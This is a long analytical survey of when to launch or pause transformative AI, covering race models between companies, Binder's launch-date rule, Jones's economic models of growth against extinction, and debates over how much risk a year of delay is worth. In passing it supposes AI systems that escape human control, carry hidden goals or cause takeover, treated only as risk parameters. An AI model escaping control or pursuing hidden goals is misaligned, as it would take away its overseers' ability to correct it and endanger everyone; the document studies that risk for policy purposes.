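Nate Soares, who wants a global ban rather than a slowdown, expects people who use AIs to help with alignment work to converge on wrong answers and then press ahead. *AI 2040* treats a total ban as a serious option but predicts that it would break down within about a decade, with less safety research done by then because researchers would have had no better systems to study.

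### Why companies don't slow down by themselves

Bostrom thinks the pause with the fewest side effects is one in which the leading developer voluntarily uses up its lead. It needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But the leading developer may have almost no lead to use. The AI Futures Project had expected leading companies to be three to nine months apart in 2025, and later put the gap at zero to two months.

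*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to reach AGI first. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows it down. When the same total resources are split among more companies, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause disaster when it arrives.

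A much simpler invented example shows why. Suppose that equal companies share a fixed pool of resources, and that each one's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. The winner's chance of causing a disaster equals the fraction of its resources that it spent on speed. Every company wants to win without causing a disaster. A company with no competitors can spend everything on safety. With two companies, each does best by spending a third of its resources on speed, with three companies two-fifths, and with very many almost half. The risk of disaster therefore rises from zero to 33%, 40% and nearly 50%, although the industry's total resources stay the same.

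Suppose one of the two companies becomes more cautious and cuts its spending on speed to 20%. The overall risk falls from 33% to 28%, but the cautious company's chance of winning safely also falls, from 33% to 30%, while its competitor's rises to 42%. Someone in charge of both companies would slow them both down, but neither company has a reason to slow down alone.

The economists' model also has a critical market size. In markets smaller than this, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, companies race even though they expect to lose from achieving it, perhaps because a company that drops out would still suffer from a competitor's disaster. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can make disaster more or less likely, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A government that limits computing power could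 therefore make the eventual launch safer or more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

This result conflicts with part of the *AI 2040* plan, under which dozens of companies in many countries would catch up with the leaders so that nobody gains too much power. More competitors do little harm while an agreement removes the reward for speed, but if the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with more competitors.

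An ideal delay may therefore not be available. According to Hamamoto, the scenario puts the chance of its own slowdown at 3 to 15% and the chance of the race at 25 to 50%. On Lifland's figures, a campaign that shifted one percentage point of probability from the race to the slowdown would cut the risk of takeover by about half a point. A backlash that raised the risk of takeover in the race by one or two points would cancel that out. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where people inside the companies do what they can with little time.

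### What was available in late 2026

Some laboratory leaders had by then publicly supported slowing down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. But if the race model is right about companies, they can sincerely want to slow down and still keep racing until somebody makes their competitors slow down too.

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already force American companies to slow down, with little preparation. It suggests starting with a temporary pause and then moving to one of two longer-term rules. One would require companies to spend 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. The other would let them automate their research only with models at least nine months old. The project would prefer a legal limit on risk, enforced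 by independent assessors, but that would take longer to set up. Fixed shares of computing power would add most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when a delay probably improves safety least.

Actual policy was much milder. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures might make companies more careful about a launch, but they don't delay it.

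In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would have begun in mid-2028, about six months before Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research.

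## Choosing a launch date when only humanity's survival counts

If waiting makes a launch safer but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, there should be a best date to launch transformative AI. That date is easiest to find for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives and fulfils its potential. She can ignore deaths from ordinary causes during the wait, so the best date depends on the risk from those other dangers and the rate of safety progress.

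### Why the length of the delay hardly matters

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom began with the case for hurrying. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10 trillion stars, each able to support 10 billion people. On those numbers, every second's delay in settling it costs more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, but Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

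He nevertheless put safety far ahead of speed. A civilisation that could last a billion years would lose only 1% of that time by starting 10 million years late, about the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of existential risk. The argument works for utilitarians who care about pleasure, and also for people who value knowledge, friendship or noble character, so long as they think more of these things is better and don't heavily discount the future.

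One percentage point for 10 million years is an exchange rate of one in a billion per year. Even the superforecasters' background risk, the lowest of the estimates above at 0.001% a year, is 10,000 times as large. On the impersonal view, then, nearly all the harm in waiting a year comes from the chance that humanity doesn't survive the year. (Thorstad's doubts about whether the future will be that long would change this.)

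The person-affecting case for hurrying depends on whether people now alive might live to enjoy an advanced civilisation. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, given how badly people forecast technology. Even a 1% chance of living for perhaps billions of subjective years could be worth an enormous amount to people now alive, unless extra life quickly loses its value.

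### Binder's rule

In 2021 Damon Binder proposed a simple model for choosing the date, in which humanity can launch a superintelligent system at any time. If the system is safe, humanity achieves its full potential and the other dangers end, and if it isn't, everyone dies. Binder seeks only to maximise the probability of the good outcome.

Let λ (lambda) be the background risk and p(t) the probability that a system launched at time t is safe. Humanity survives until t with probability e^(−λt), so

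chance of success = e^(−λt) × p(t)

Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer but gives other dangers more time to strike. Differentiating gives the net effect:

rate of change = e^(−λt) × (p′ − λp)

Here p′ is the rate at which p, the chance of a safe launch, is rising. Waiting helps as long as p′/p is greater than the background risk λ, and the best launch date comes when the two are equal. For example, if another year would raise p from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%, waiting is worthwhile unless the background risk for that year is higher than 1.25%.

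Now suppose that launch risk, q = 1 − p, falls at a constant proportional rate k. Then p′ = kq, and the condition for the best date becomes kq = λ(1 − q). Solving for q gives the risk cutoff:

q = λ ÷ (λ + k)

In Binder's example, background risk is 0.1% a year and safety progress is 10% a year, so the actor would launch once the risk from launching falls to about 1%. If background risk were 1% a year and safety progress stayed the same, that cutoff would be about 9%. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of background risk to the rate of safety progress, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

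| Background risk per year | Cutoff if launch risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (superforecasters) | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 0.08% (Ord, without AI) | 7% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 5% |

If the launch risk is 10% today, Binder's example implies a wait of 23 years. That is much longer than the ten years in the invented example, which compared only two dates. With the invented example's slower safety progress, the best wait would be 28 years. But most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first ten years. Launching immediately gives humanity a 90% chance of success, waiting ten years gives 95.4%, and waiting 23 years gives 96.7%. Waiting 40 years, 17 years past the best date, still gives 95.9%. Someone who cares only about survival can therefore miss the best date by a decade or more and lower the chance of success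 only slightly, provided she doesn't launch straight away.

Waiting is also worthwhile only up to a limit, because safety research can at best raise p to 100%. If p is 90% now and background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving a 105-year wait is 90%, so even a perfectly safe launch at the end of it would be no better than launching today. If p is only 25% now, the limit is nearly 1,400 years. A permanent ban is always the worst choice, as it was in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model.

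The rule can mislead if safety progress is uneven. Suppose research stalls for five years before a new method makes AI much safer. During the stall p′ is zero, so the rule favours launching immediately, even though waiting might be far better. Binder notes that his condition only compares a launch date with dates just before and after it.

### When a safety advance brings the launch forward

Binder also considers actors who care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that fears a nuclear attack might estimate its own risk of destruction at 1% a year. It would launch once the risk from launching fell to 9%, although humanity would do better if it waited until that risk fell to 1%.

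He concludes that spreading a safety technique could increase the total risk. Suppose the risk of extinction from launching is 12%, so even the frightened government prefers to wait. Researchers then publish a technique that cuts the risk to 8%. The government launches at once, exposing humanity to that risk when it could have waited for a much safer launch.

This argument holds only if something would have stopped the government from launching had the researchers not published. Without the new technique, ordinary progress at 10% a year would bring the risk down to 9% in about three years, and the same government would launch then, at a higher risk than if the researchers had published. But an unexpected treaty might have taken the decision away from the government after two years. If the other countries then waited for the 1% cutoff, humanity's chance of success would have been about 97%,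 compared with 92% after publication.

### Comparing AI with the other dangers

Before Binder, Open Philanthropy's *Differential technological development* estimated how much extra AI risk would cancel out the benefit of getting AI sooner. It used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant gave humanity a 19% chance of going extinct by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. Spreading the other 14 points evenly over 2015 to 2100 gives about 0.16 points a year. If safe AI would end those other dangers, getting it five years earlier would remove about 0.8 points of risk. An increase in AI risk of about a sixth, from 5% to 5.8%, would cancel out that benefit.

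The post also supposes that 20 more years of research would halve the AI risk, from 5% to 2.5%. That is an average reduction of 0.125 percentage points a year, less than the 0.16 points of yearly risk from other dangers, so on average, speeding up AI would make humanity safer. But the best launch date depends on how much risk each year of research removes. If AI risk falls by a constant percentage each year, the first year removes 0.17 points and the twentieth only 0.09. By Binder's rule, humanity should then wait about three years before launching.

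Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a more detailed comparison. He guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics add up to about 0.003% a year, some 300 times smaller than that reduction. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese thought, humanity could delay for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

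New technologies are a bigger worry. McAleese treats engineered pandemics and other dangers from future technologies as one-off risks, like AI, that people face when the technology arrives. Ord's estimates for these risks add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first, it might help humanity survive the other risks, all of which humanity would have to survive without its help if it came last.

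McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if AI risk is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it if AI risk is relatively low. Comparing totals is a poor test because the effect of delay depends on how much an extra year changes each risk. If AI risk is 10% and no amount of research can reduce it, delay only adds danger, even if the other risks are much smaller. His yearly figures are more useful. Spread evenly, the 8% comes to about 0.08 points a year, far less than the one-point reduction in AI risk he expects from a year of research.

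However, the risk is probably not spread evenly over time. All 8 percentage points might fall in a single decade, when people first become able to make a deadly virus at home. If AI could be launched just before that decade with a 20% risk, or just after it with a 10% risk, humanity's chance of success would be 80% if it launched before and 83% if it waited. If research over the decade lowered the launch risk only to 15%, waiting would give a 78% chance, so launching before would be better. But while the dangerous decade is still far off, delaying AI by a year would add almost no risk.

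McAleese would prefer to slow down the other dangerous technologies too, so that researchers have more time for alignment without humanity facing those technologies first. His assumption of steady progress also favours a long wait, because it implies that cutting the risk from 2% to 1% is no harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, and so that alignment research eliminates the risk in 50 years. If the last few percentage points are the hardest to remove, the best launch date is sooner.

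### When today's AI is part of the danger

Binder's background risk comes from things other than the system being launched. But during a late pause, companies may already be running AI systems that could escape human control. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, extends Binder's condition to this case. The value of a month's pause is roughly

(share of later danger that a month's research removes × danger still ahead) − danger from current systems during the month

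Gan illustrates the tradeoff with the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff that has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. He assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. At the start of the takeoff, a month's pause removes about 50 times as much risk as it adds, because existing systems are still fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. After about 16 months, a pause adds more risk than it removes, because the current system is already very dangerous and there is little later danger left for new research to reduce.

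This seems to conflict with Bostrom's view that late delays are worth more than early ones, but the conflict depends on how safety research works. Gan finds that if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, the best time to start a year-long pause is still the beginning. If half of what researchers learn from early systems is also useless for the final ones, the best time moves to about the ninth month. Gan counts only the danger during the takeoff. If dangerous systems remained a threat afterwards, late research would have more danger left to reduce.

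Gan chose his figure of 8.3% to match the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing development by limiting companies' research computing power would increase the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the world would spend longer living with each dangerous system. A year's pause at the start would still reduce the risk by nearly five points, because companies would gain computing power during the pause and then pass through the most dangerous stages faster. That second result assumes that rapid progress isn't dangerous in itself, which people who worry about unused computing power would dispute.

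### How much risk to accept for a year

Binder's model implies an exchange rate. A year's delay reduces humanity's chance of success by the background risk multiplied by the chance that the launch would have worked:

exchange rate = λ × (1 − launch risk)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk of 10%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by more than 0.09 percentage points. If the launch risk is 75%, the threshold falls to 0.025 points, because surviving another year is worth less when the launch will probably fail anyway. Someone who already knows this threshold, her exchange rate, can divide it by the fraction of launch risk that safety work removes each year to find her risk cutoff, the launch risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

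Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025) argues that people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down mostly want the same outcome, so whoever is wrong about the danger loses even if they win the political fight. Some commenters replied that the two sides also differ in how much risk they would accept, and several proposed exchange rates between delay and risk.

| Who | What the rate covers | Exchange rate per year | Cutoff if launch risk falls 10% a year |
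|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Riggs | Equal concern for everyone alive today | 1% | 10% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Everything, including worse governance later | 0.1% | 1% |
| Oliver Habryka | His guess at what society would endorse | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | The plain trade against ordinary deaths | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| Bostrom in 2003 | Lost time on the impersonal view | 0.0000001% | 0.000001% |

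Greenblatt, whose plans for slowing AI appeared in the previous section, gave two rates that differ by a factor of 50. The higher one assumes that the US government is already taking strong action against misalignment and causing many years of delay. He puts the chance of a shock such as a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic at around 1% a year, and thinks it might well leave less careful people in charge of the launch. If such a shock added ten percentage points to the launch risk on average, this alone would account for the 0.1%. Binder's model omits this effect because its background disasters either kill everyone or change nothing.

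Habryka at first read the 0.1% as the extinction risk worth accepting in exchange for a year of benefits, and called it very aggressive. He doubted that any government would knowingly accept it. Greenblatt replied that governments already seem to accept large risks from nuclear weapons, and that people may treat adding 0.1% of risk to gain a year differently from giving up a year to remove 0.1%. After Greenblatt explained what the number covered, Habryka agreed that it made sense. For the simple trade of risk for benefits, Greenblatt's figure is 0.002%, which is stricter than Habryka's guess about what society would accept.

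Greenblatt estimates that about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay could allow up to that share of the people alive today to die. At the lower rate, he would accept only a 0.002% risk of existential catastrophe to prevent those deaths, which implies that he considers the catastrophe about 350 times as bad as the death of everyone now living.

Riggs reasoned that because roughly 1% of people die each year, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers AI risk by at least one percentage point. Michael Dickens pointed out that this gives no weight to people who haven't been born yet, and Riggs agreed. Riggs also noted that someone who cared mostly about their young children would wait a year for a reduction of 0.1 points, or perhaps even 0.02, since children rarely die.

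Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1% than to 0.1%. He pointed to how much people spend on health care and how little on preventing extinction. Greenblatt answered that people also spend very little on fighting ageing, and seem to care far more about children living full lives than about the old living longer. Barnett replied that a lot of ordinary medicine is in effect research on ageing. Spending is weak evidence here anyway, because nobody can buy a safer launch the way a patient can buy treatment for herself.

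The disagreement about values may matter less than it seems. Barnett puts the risk that AI directly causes extinction within 30 years at about 4%. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed two-year pause could cut takeover risk by a third to a half. If such a pause halved Barnett's 4%, it would remove two percentage points of risk. That would break even at an exchange rate of 1% a year and be well worth it at any of the lower rates. Barnett rejects such a pause mainly because he doubts it would make AI much safer, and he said that he and Greenblatt probably disagreed mainly about facts.

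### Deaths, better futures and worse ones

Binder's model gives no weight to ordinary deaths. In his example with a launch risk of 10%, extending the wait from ten years to 23 raises humanity's chance of success by less than 1.5 percentage points. About 800 million people would die of ordinary causes during those 13 years, and launching after ten years might save many of them. Replacing the background risk with the average person's mortality of 0.76% a year raises the cutoff from 1% to about 7% and shortens the wait from 23 years to three and a half.

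The model also ignores the years people would live before a disaster. A commenter, J Bostock, argued that if AI would otherwise kill everyone in ten years, a five-year pause would be well worth having even if it only postponed the end. Such a pause has no value in Binder's model. If safety research makes no progress, the model's cutoff rises to 100%, which means humanity should launch immediately even at a risk of 70%. Greenblatt considers a similar case and thinks most people would want to delay indefinitely, perhaps whenever the launch would kill more than 5 to 20% of people in expectation. He would be unhappy with that himself, because he cares mostly about the long-run future.

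Binder also assumes that all successful launches are equally good. If the value of success, V, depends on the date, waiting is worthwhile as long as

p′/p + V′/V > λ

Suppose ten years of negotiation would lead countries to share power more fairly, making a successful future 5% better. That gain is about 0.5% a year, five times the background risk in Binder's example, so it would justify the delay even if the launch got no safer. If democracies were likely to weaken during the wait, the same calculation could favour launching sooner.

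For simplicity, Binder leaves out outcomes that could be worse than extinction, such as a future in which vast numbers of beings suffer. If extinction counts as zero and a failed launch is on average as bad as a successful one is good, the cutoff in his example halves from 1% to 0.5%. If a failed launch instead leads to a future run by AI that is half as good as success, the cutoff doubles to 2%.

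## Economic models of growth against extinction

Binder's rule depends only on whether humanity survives, not on the wealth that transformative AI might bring. Economists who want to include that wealth have to decide how much extra consumption would make up for a given chance of death. People make such trades when they choose between a safer job and a better-paid one, and governments use these choices to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

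### The value of a year of life

Suppose each of 10,000 workers would give up $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and US government agencies use figures of around $10 million or more. It describes what people would pay to avoid small risks, and a typical worker wouldn't have $10 million to save herself from certain death.

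Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, turns this into a value per year. A typical 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what an American consumes in a year. In symbols,

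v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the utility of living for a year at consumption c, with death counted as zero, and u′(c) is the utility that one more dollar of consumption adds.

The utility curvature γ determines how v changes as people get richer. If γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. For example, if γ is 2 and consumption c is measured in multiples of what the average American has today, utility is 7 − 1/c. This is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite consumption, so a year of unlimited wealth would be only a sixth better than a year of ordinary American life.

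### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simpler of Jones's two models, consumption grows by 10% for every year that people run an AI, but each year also carries a fixed risk that it kills everyone. People have only to choose how long to run it. Another year adds g × u′(c) × c to utility, where g is the growth rate, and costs δ × u(c), where δ is the yearly risk. They should therefore keep going until

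v(c) = g ÷ δ

Suppose AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. In the model, society should stop using it once v, the ratio of the value of a year of life to yearly consumption, reaches 10, up from 6 today. Under log utility, this happens only after consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, chance of extinction. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2, then v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. In that case v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

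| Yearly risk while AI runs | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% total risk | 11 years, 5% | 6 years, 3% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% | 2.4 years, 2% |
| 2% | never | never | never |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g ÷ δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never turn the AI on, however curved their utility function is. The cutoff is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Under log utility, people should run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but not at all if it is 2%. Jones calls both figures "completely made up", and no forecaster knows the risk nearly precisely enough to choose between them.

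The top row, which applies Jones's rule to a lower yearly risk, also shows that under log utility, making the AI safer per year oddly raises the total risk people should take. It rises from 33% to 50% because they keep running the AI until they are about a million times richer. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63%. It is hard to believe that a millionfold increase in consumption is worth a 50% chance of extinction, and this seems a better reason to doubt log utility at extreme wealth than to take the gamble.

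Jones's simpler model also assumes that growth stops whenever the AI is off. Tom Houlden (2024), in a forum post extending *The AI Dilemma*, allows 2% growth without it. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly extinction risk, the best length of time to run the AI then drops from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from 31% to 14%. Much of the apparent case for accepting the risk therefore came from assuming no growth without AI.

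### A single launch risk, with and without longer lives

Jones's fuller model replaces the invented yearly risk with a question: if AI carries a single launch risk, how high could that risk be before people should refuse? Without AI, consumption grows at 2% and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows at 10% and mortality may fall. Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year, counting later years for less. The risk cutoff is

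cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare if AI succeeds)

With γ = 2, welfare for each person alive at the start is

welfare = 7 ÷ r − 1 ÷ (r + g)

Here r is the effective discount rate, the ordinary discount rate minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate. Jones sets it at 2%, half of which is mortality. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone were infinitely rich, and the second is how far welfare falls short of that. Without AI, welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI and 10% growth, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

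If AI also halves mortality, r falls to 1.5%, welfare rises to 466.7 − 8.7 = 458, and the cutoff rises to 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from longer lives, since the cutoff would still be 26% if AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%.

| What a successful AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 10% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 17% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
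| 10% growth, half the mortality | 57% | 34% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption, half the mortality | 95% | 38% | 30% | 27% |

The column for γ = 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, applies Jones's formula to a case he didn't report. In the columns to its right, even infinite consumption barely raises the cutoff, because 10% growth soon brings people close to the ceiling anyway.

Longer lives, unlike extra consumption, can be compared directly with extinction risk because both change a person's chance of dying. Someone who faces a 1% yearly chance of dying would be safer if AI cut ordinary mortality to 0.5% and added a 0.4% yearly chance of extinction, since her total risk would fall to 0.9%. This comparison needs no utility function, because only the total matters to her. Jones wrote in slides from August 2025, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." The value of extra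 consumption does depend on a utility function, which flattens as consumption rises. However sharply it flattens, halving mortality keeps the cutoff at 25% or more, because future years then get a third more weight on average.

There is little evidence for the assumed halving of mortality. The expert panel's forecasts of American life expectancy imply that mortality in 2100 would be only about a tenth lower under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. Putting that into Jones's formula with γ = 2 gives a cutoff of about 10%, which is twice the cutoff for growth alone but far below 29%. Even the 10% figure is generous, because it assumes that the whole gain arrives on launch day.

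Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and that their cutoffs would be lower. Ethics aside, the two are equal in his model only because births are proportional to population, so losing a tenth of humanity makes every later generation a tenth smaller. Real populations have recovered from wars and plagues, so the model understates how bad extinction is relative to losing part of the population.

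### How curved utility is

The cutoff for growth alone ranges from 35% to 1.9% depending on γ, so it matters which value of γ is right. Danial Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, cites studies finding that a 10% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 5 to 10%. In Jones's framework, this implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8, below every value in the table.

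Jones's simpler model gives an implausible result when γ is 0.5. The value of life then rises more slowly than consumption, so a richer society has even more reason to gamble, and the best policy at a 1% yearly risk is to run the AI for ever. Extinction would be practically certain, but the tiny chance of surviving with enormous wealth would outweigh it. Similarly, in his fuller model, if γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones calls this implication "unappealing" and cites a large economic literature that concentrates on γ above 1.

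Lashkari's evidence shows that the value of life doesn't support the columns that favor caution. But it comes from comparing people at today's incomes, so it is weak evidence about a world in which everyone is 50 times richer.

The ceiling may also be too low. Houlden mentions Philip Trammell's objection that new products keep changing what money can buy. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago couldn't have bought antibiotics. If AI invents things that nobody can buy today at any price, it raises the ceiling, and the cutoffs with γ at 2 or 3 are too strict.

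### Giving more weight to the future

At an effective discount rate of 2%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as one today. When Jones lowers the rate to 0.55%, the cutoff with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, assuming AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does, because ordinary growth would make later generations rich even without AI. AI would only make them rich sooner, while extinction would prevent them from living at all.

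If AI also halves mortality, the same change in the discount rate raises the cutoff to 91%. Mortality is part of the effective discount rate, so a successful launch cuts that rate from 0.55% to 0.05%. The future with AI then gets 11 times the weight of the future without it, which justifies launching at up to a 10-in-11 risk of extinction.

Much of this comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Houlden finds the same effect in the simpler model. If AI increased the population each year by the same percentage as the yearly risk of extinction, the expected number of people would stay the same, so running it for another year would never look like a mistake. Jones therefore gives another example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. With no discounting, the cutoff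 is 50%.

Even that figure depends on the choice being now or never. Suppose, in Jones's example, that humanity will last 10,000 years and that medicine would double lifespans within a century without AI. Launching now then gains only half a century's worth of life out of 10,000 years, and the cutoff falls to 0.5%. Being patient justifies a large gamble only if nothing else would ever bring the longer lives, which might be true under a permanent ban but isn't under a ten-year delay.

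### When the launch can wait

Jones says that if safety work can lower the risk, it may be best to delay until it can't be lowered further, and only then apply his cutoffs. His fuller model is easy to extend this way. Suppose, as in the ten-year example, that launch risk starts at 10% and halves every ten years, and that consumption grows at 2% during the wait. Using γ = 2 and Jones's other values gives these results:

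| What a successful AI brings | Cutoff if now or never | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 31 years | 1.2% |
| 10% growth, half the mortality | 29% | 5 years | 7% |

When AI halves mortality, the risk of launching is a third of the highest level acceptable in a choice between launching now and never launching. Waiting five years is better than launching now, though the gain is small, about half a percent of total welfare. Jones's 29% comes from comparing launching with never launching, so it doesn't by itself justify launching immediately.

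Houlden studies pauses in the simpler model, with 30% growth while AI runs and a 1% yearly risk. He assumes that a six-month pause would cut the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only if utility has low curvature and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The largest gain is 3.27% in the value of the future, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. With high curvature, people would run the AI only briefly, so a pause would have less total risk to reduce.

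He then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20% for each year of waiting. In his original results, the best choice in many cases was not to pause. In August 2025 he reported that his code had settled on pause lengths that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, without checking whether a very different length was better still. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases where the published table shows no pause. He left the old table in the post, so readers who rely on it will underestimate the case for a pause.

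In Houlden's model, pausing makes AI safer automatically, though he notes that someone would have to do the safety research. Gan includes that research in his model and estimates what customers would lose if an AI company moved its computing power into it before developing stronger models. In the most demanding case he considers, customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and the risk of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

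Gan doesn't convert the lost services and the risk into a common unit, but Jones's scale allows the comparison. If AI services were worth as much as everything people now consume, the pause would lose about two-thirds of a year's consumption. A statistical life is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption (Jones's later work uses $56,000 a year), so cutting the risk by 67 percentage points is worth about 120 years' consumption. The benefit of the pause would exceed the loss even if Gan had overestimated the safety gain a hundredfold.

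### Waiting to learn whether there is a danger

Waiting may also be useful even if it does nothing to make AI safer, because people might learn how dangerous it is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and the harm they do is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

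In the worked example, there is a 20% chance that such a disaster is coming, and if so it arrives after 20 years on average. If no disaster has happened, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

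It seems strange that a better technology should spread more slowly. But a faster-growing technology also does more harm if it goes wrong, since the harm grows with its abilities. Faster growth also makes the later benefits loom larger next to the early ones, so a few years' delay costs proportionally less. (Bostrom's argument about settling the galaxies has the same structure.)

This model gives good support for caution about technologies that are harmful and hard to withdraw, such as AI tools in schools, but weaker support for delaying a superintelligence. Its disasters don't include extinction. The new technology's growth rate must also stay below the 4% discount rate, which rules out the 10% growth that Jones considers. And people in the model learn at the same speed whether the technology is used in every sector or none, but 40 years without a disaster would do little to reassure someone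 who fears an AI with hidden goals if nobody had turned it on.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people learn both by waiting and by using the technology. They recommend a cap on how far a company can scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. They prove that this rule guarantees the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much it cares about harm to others. If there are finitely many possible scales, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A fixed ten-year pause has no such guarantee, since the evidence might change in its second year.

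### Paying for safety

If AI development goes ahead, people can still spend money on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses Covid-19 as a benchmark for this spending. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The median AI researcher puts the existential risk from AI at around 5%, so by the same standard people should be willing to spend at least as large a share of GDP on reducing it. Jones concedes that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount for Covid. Lashkari adds that Covid was visibly killing people and that the costs of responding were clear, neither of which is true of AI.

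The value of a statistical life gives a firmer basis. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is between 5 and 6% of GDP a year. The calculation excludes future generations, but the result is the most that people should pay to remove the entire risk, and nobody knows how much of the risk money can remove.

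Jones's model assumes in its baseline case that the extinction risk from AI is 1%, that spending could eliminate at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but was zero in a third of the simulations.

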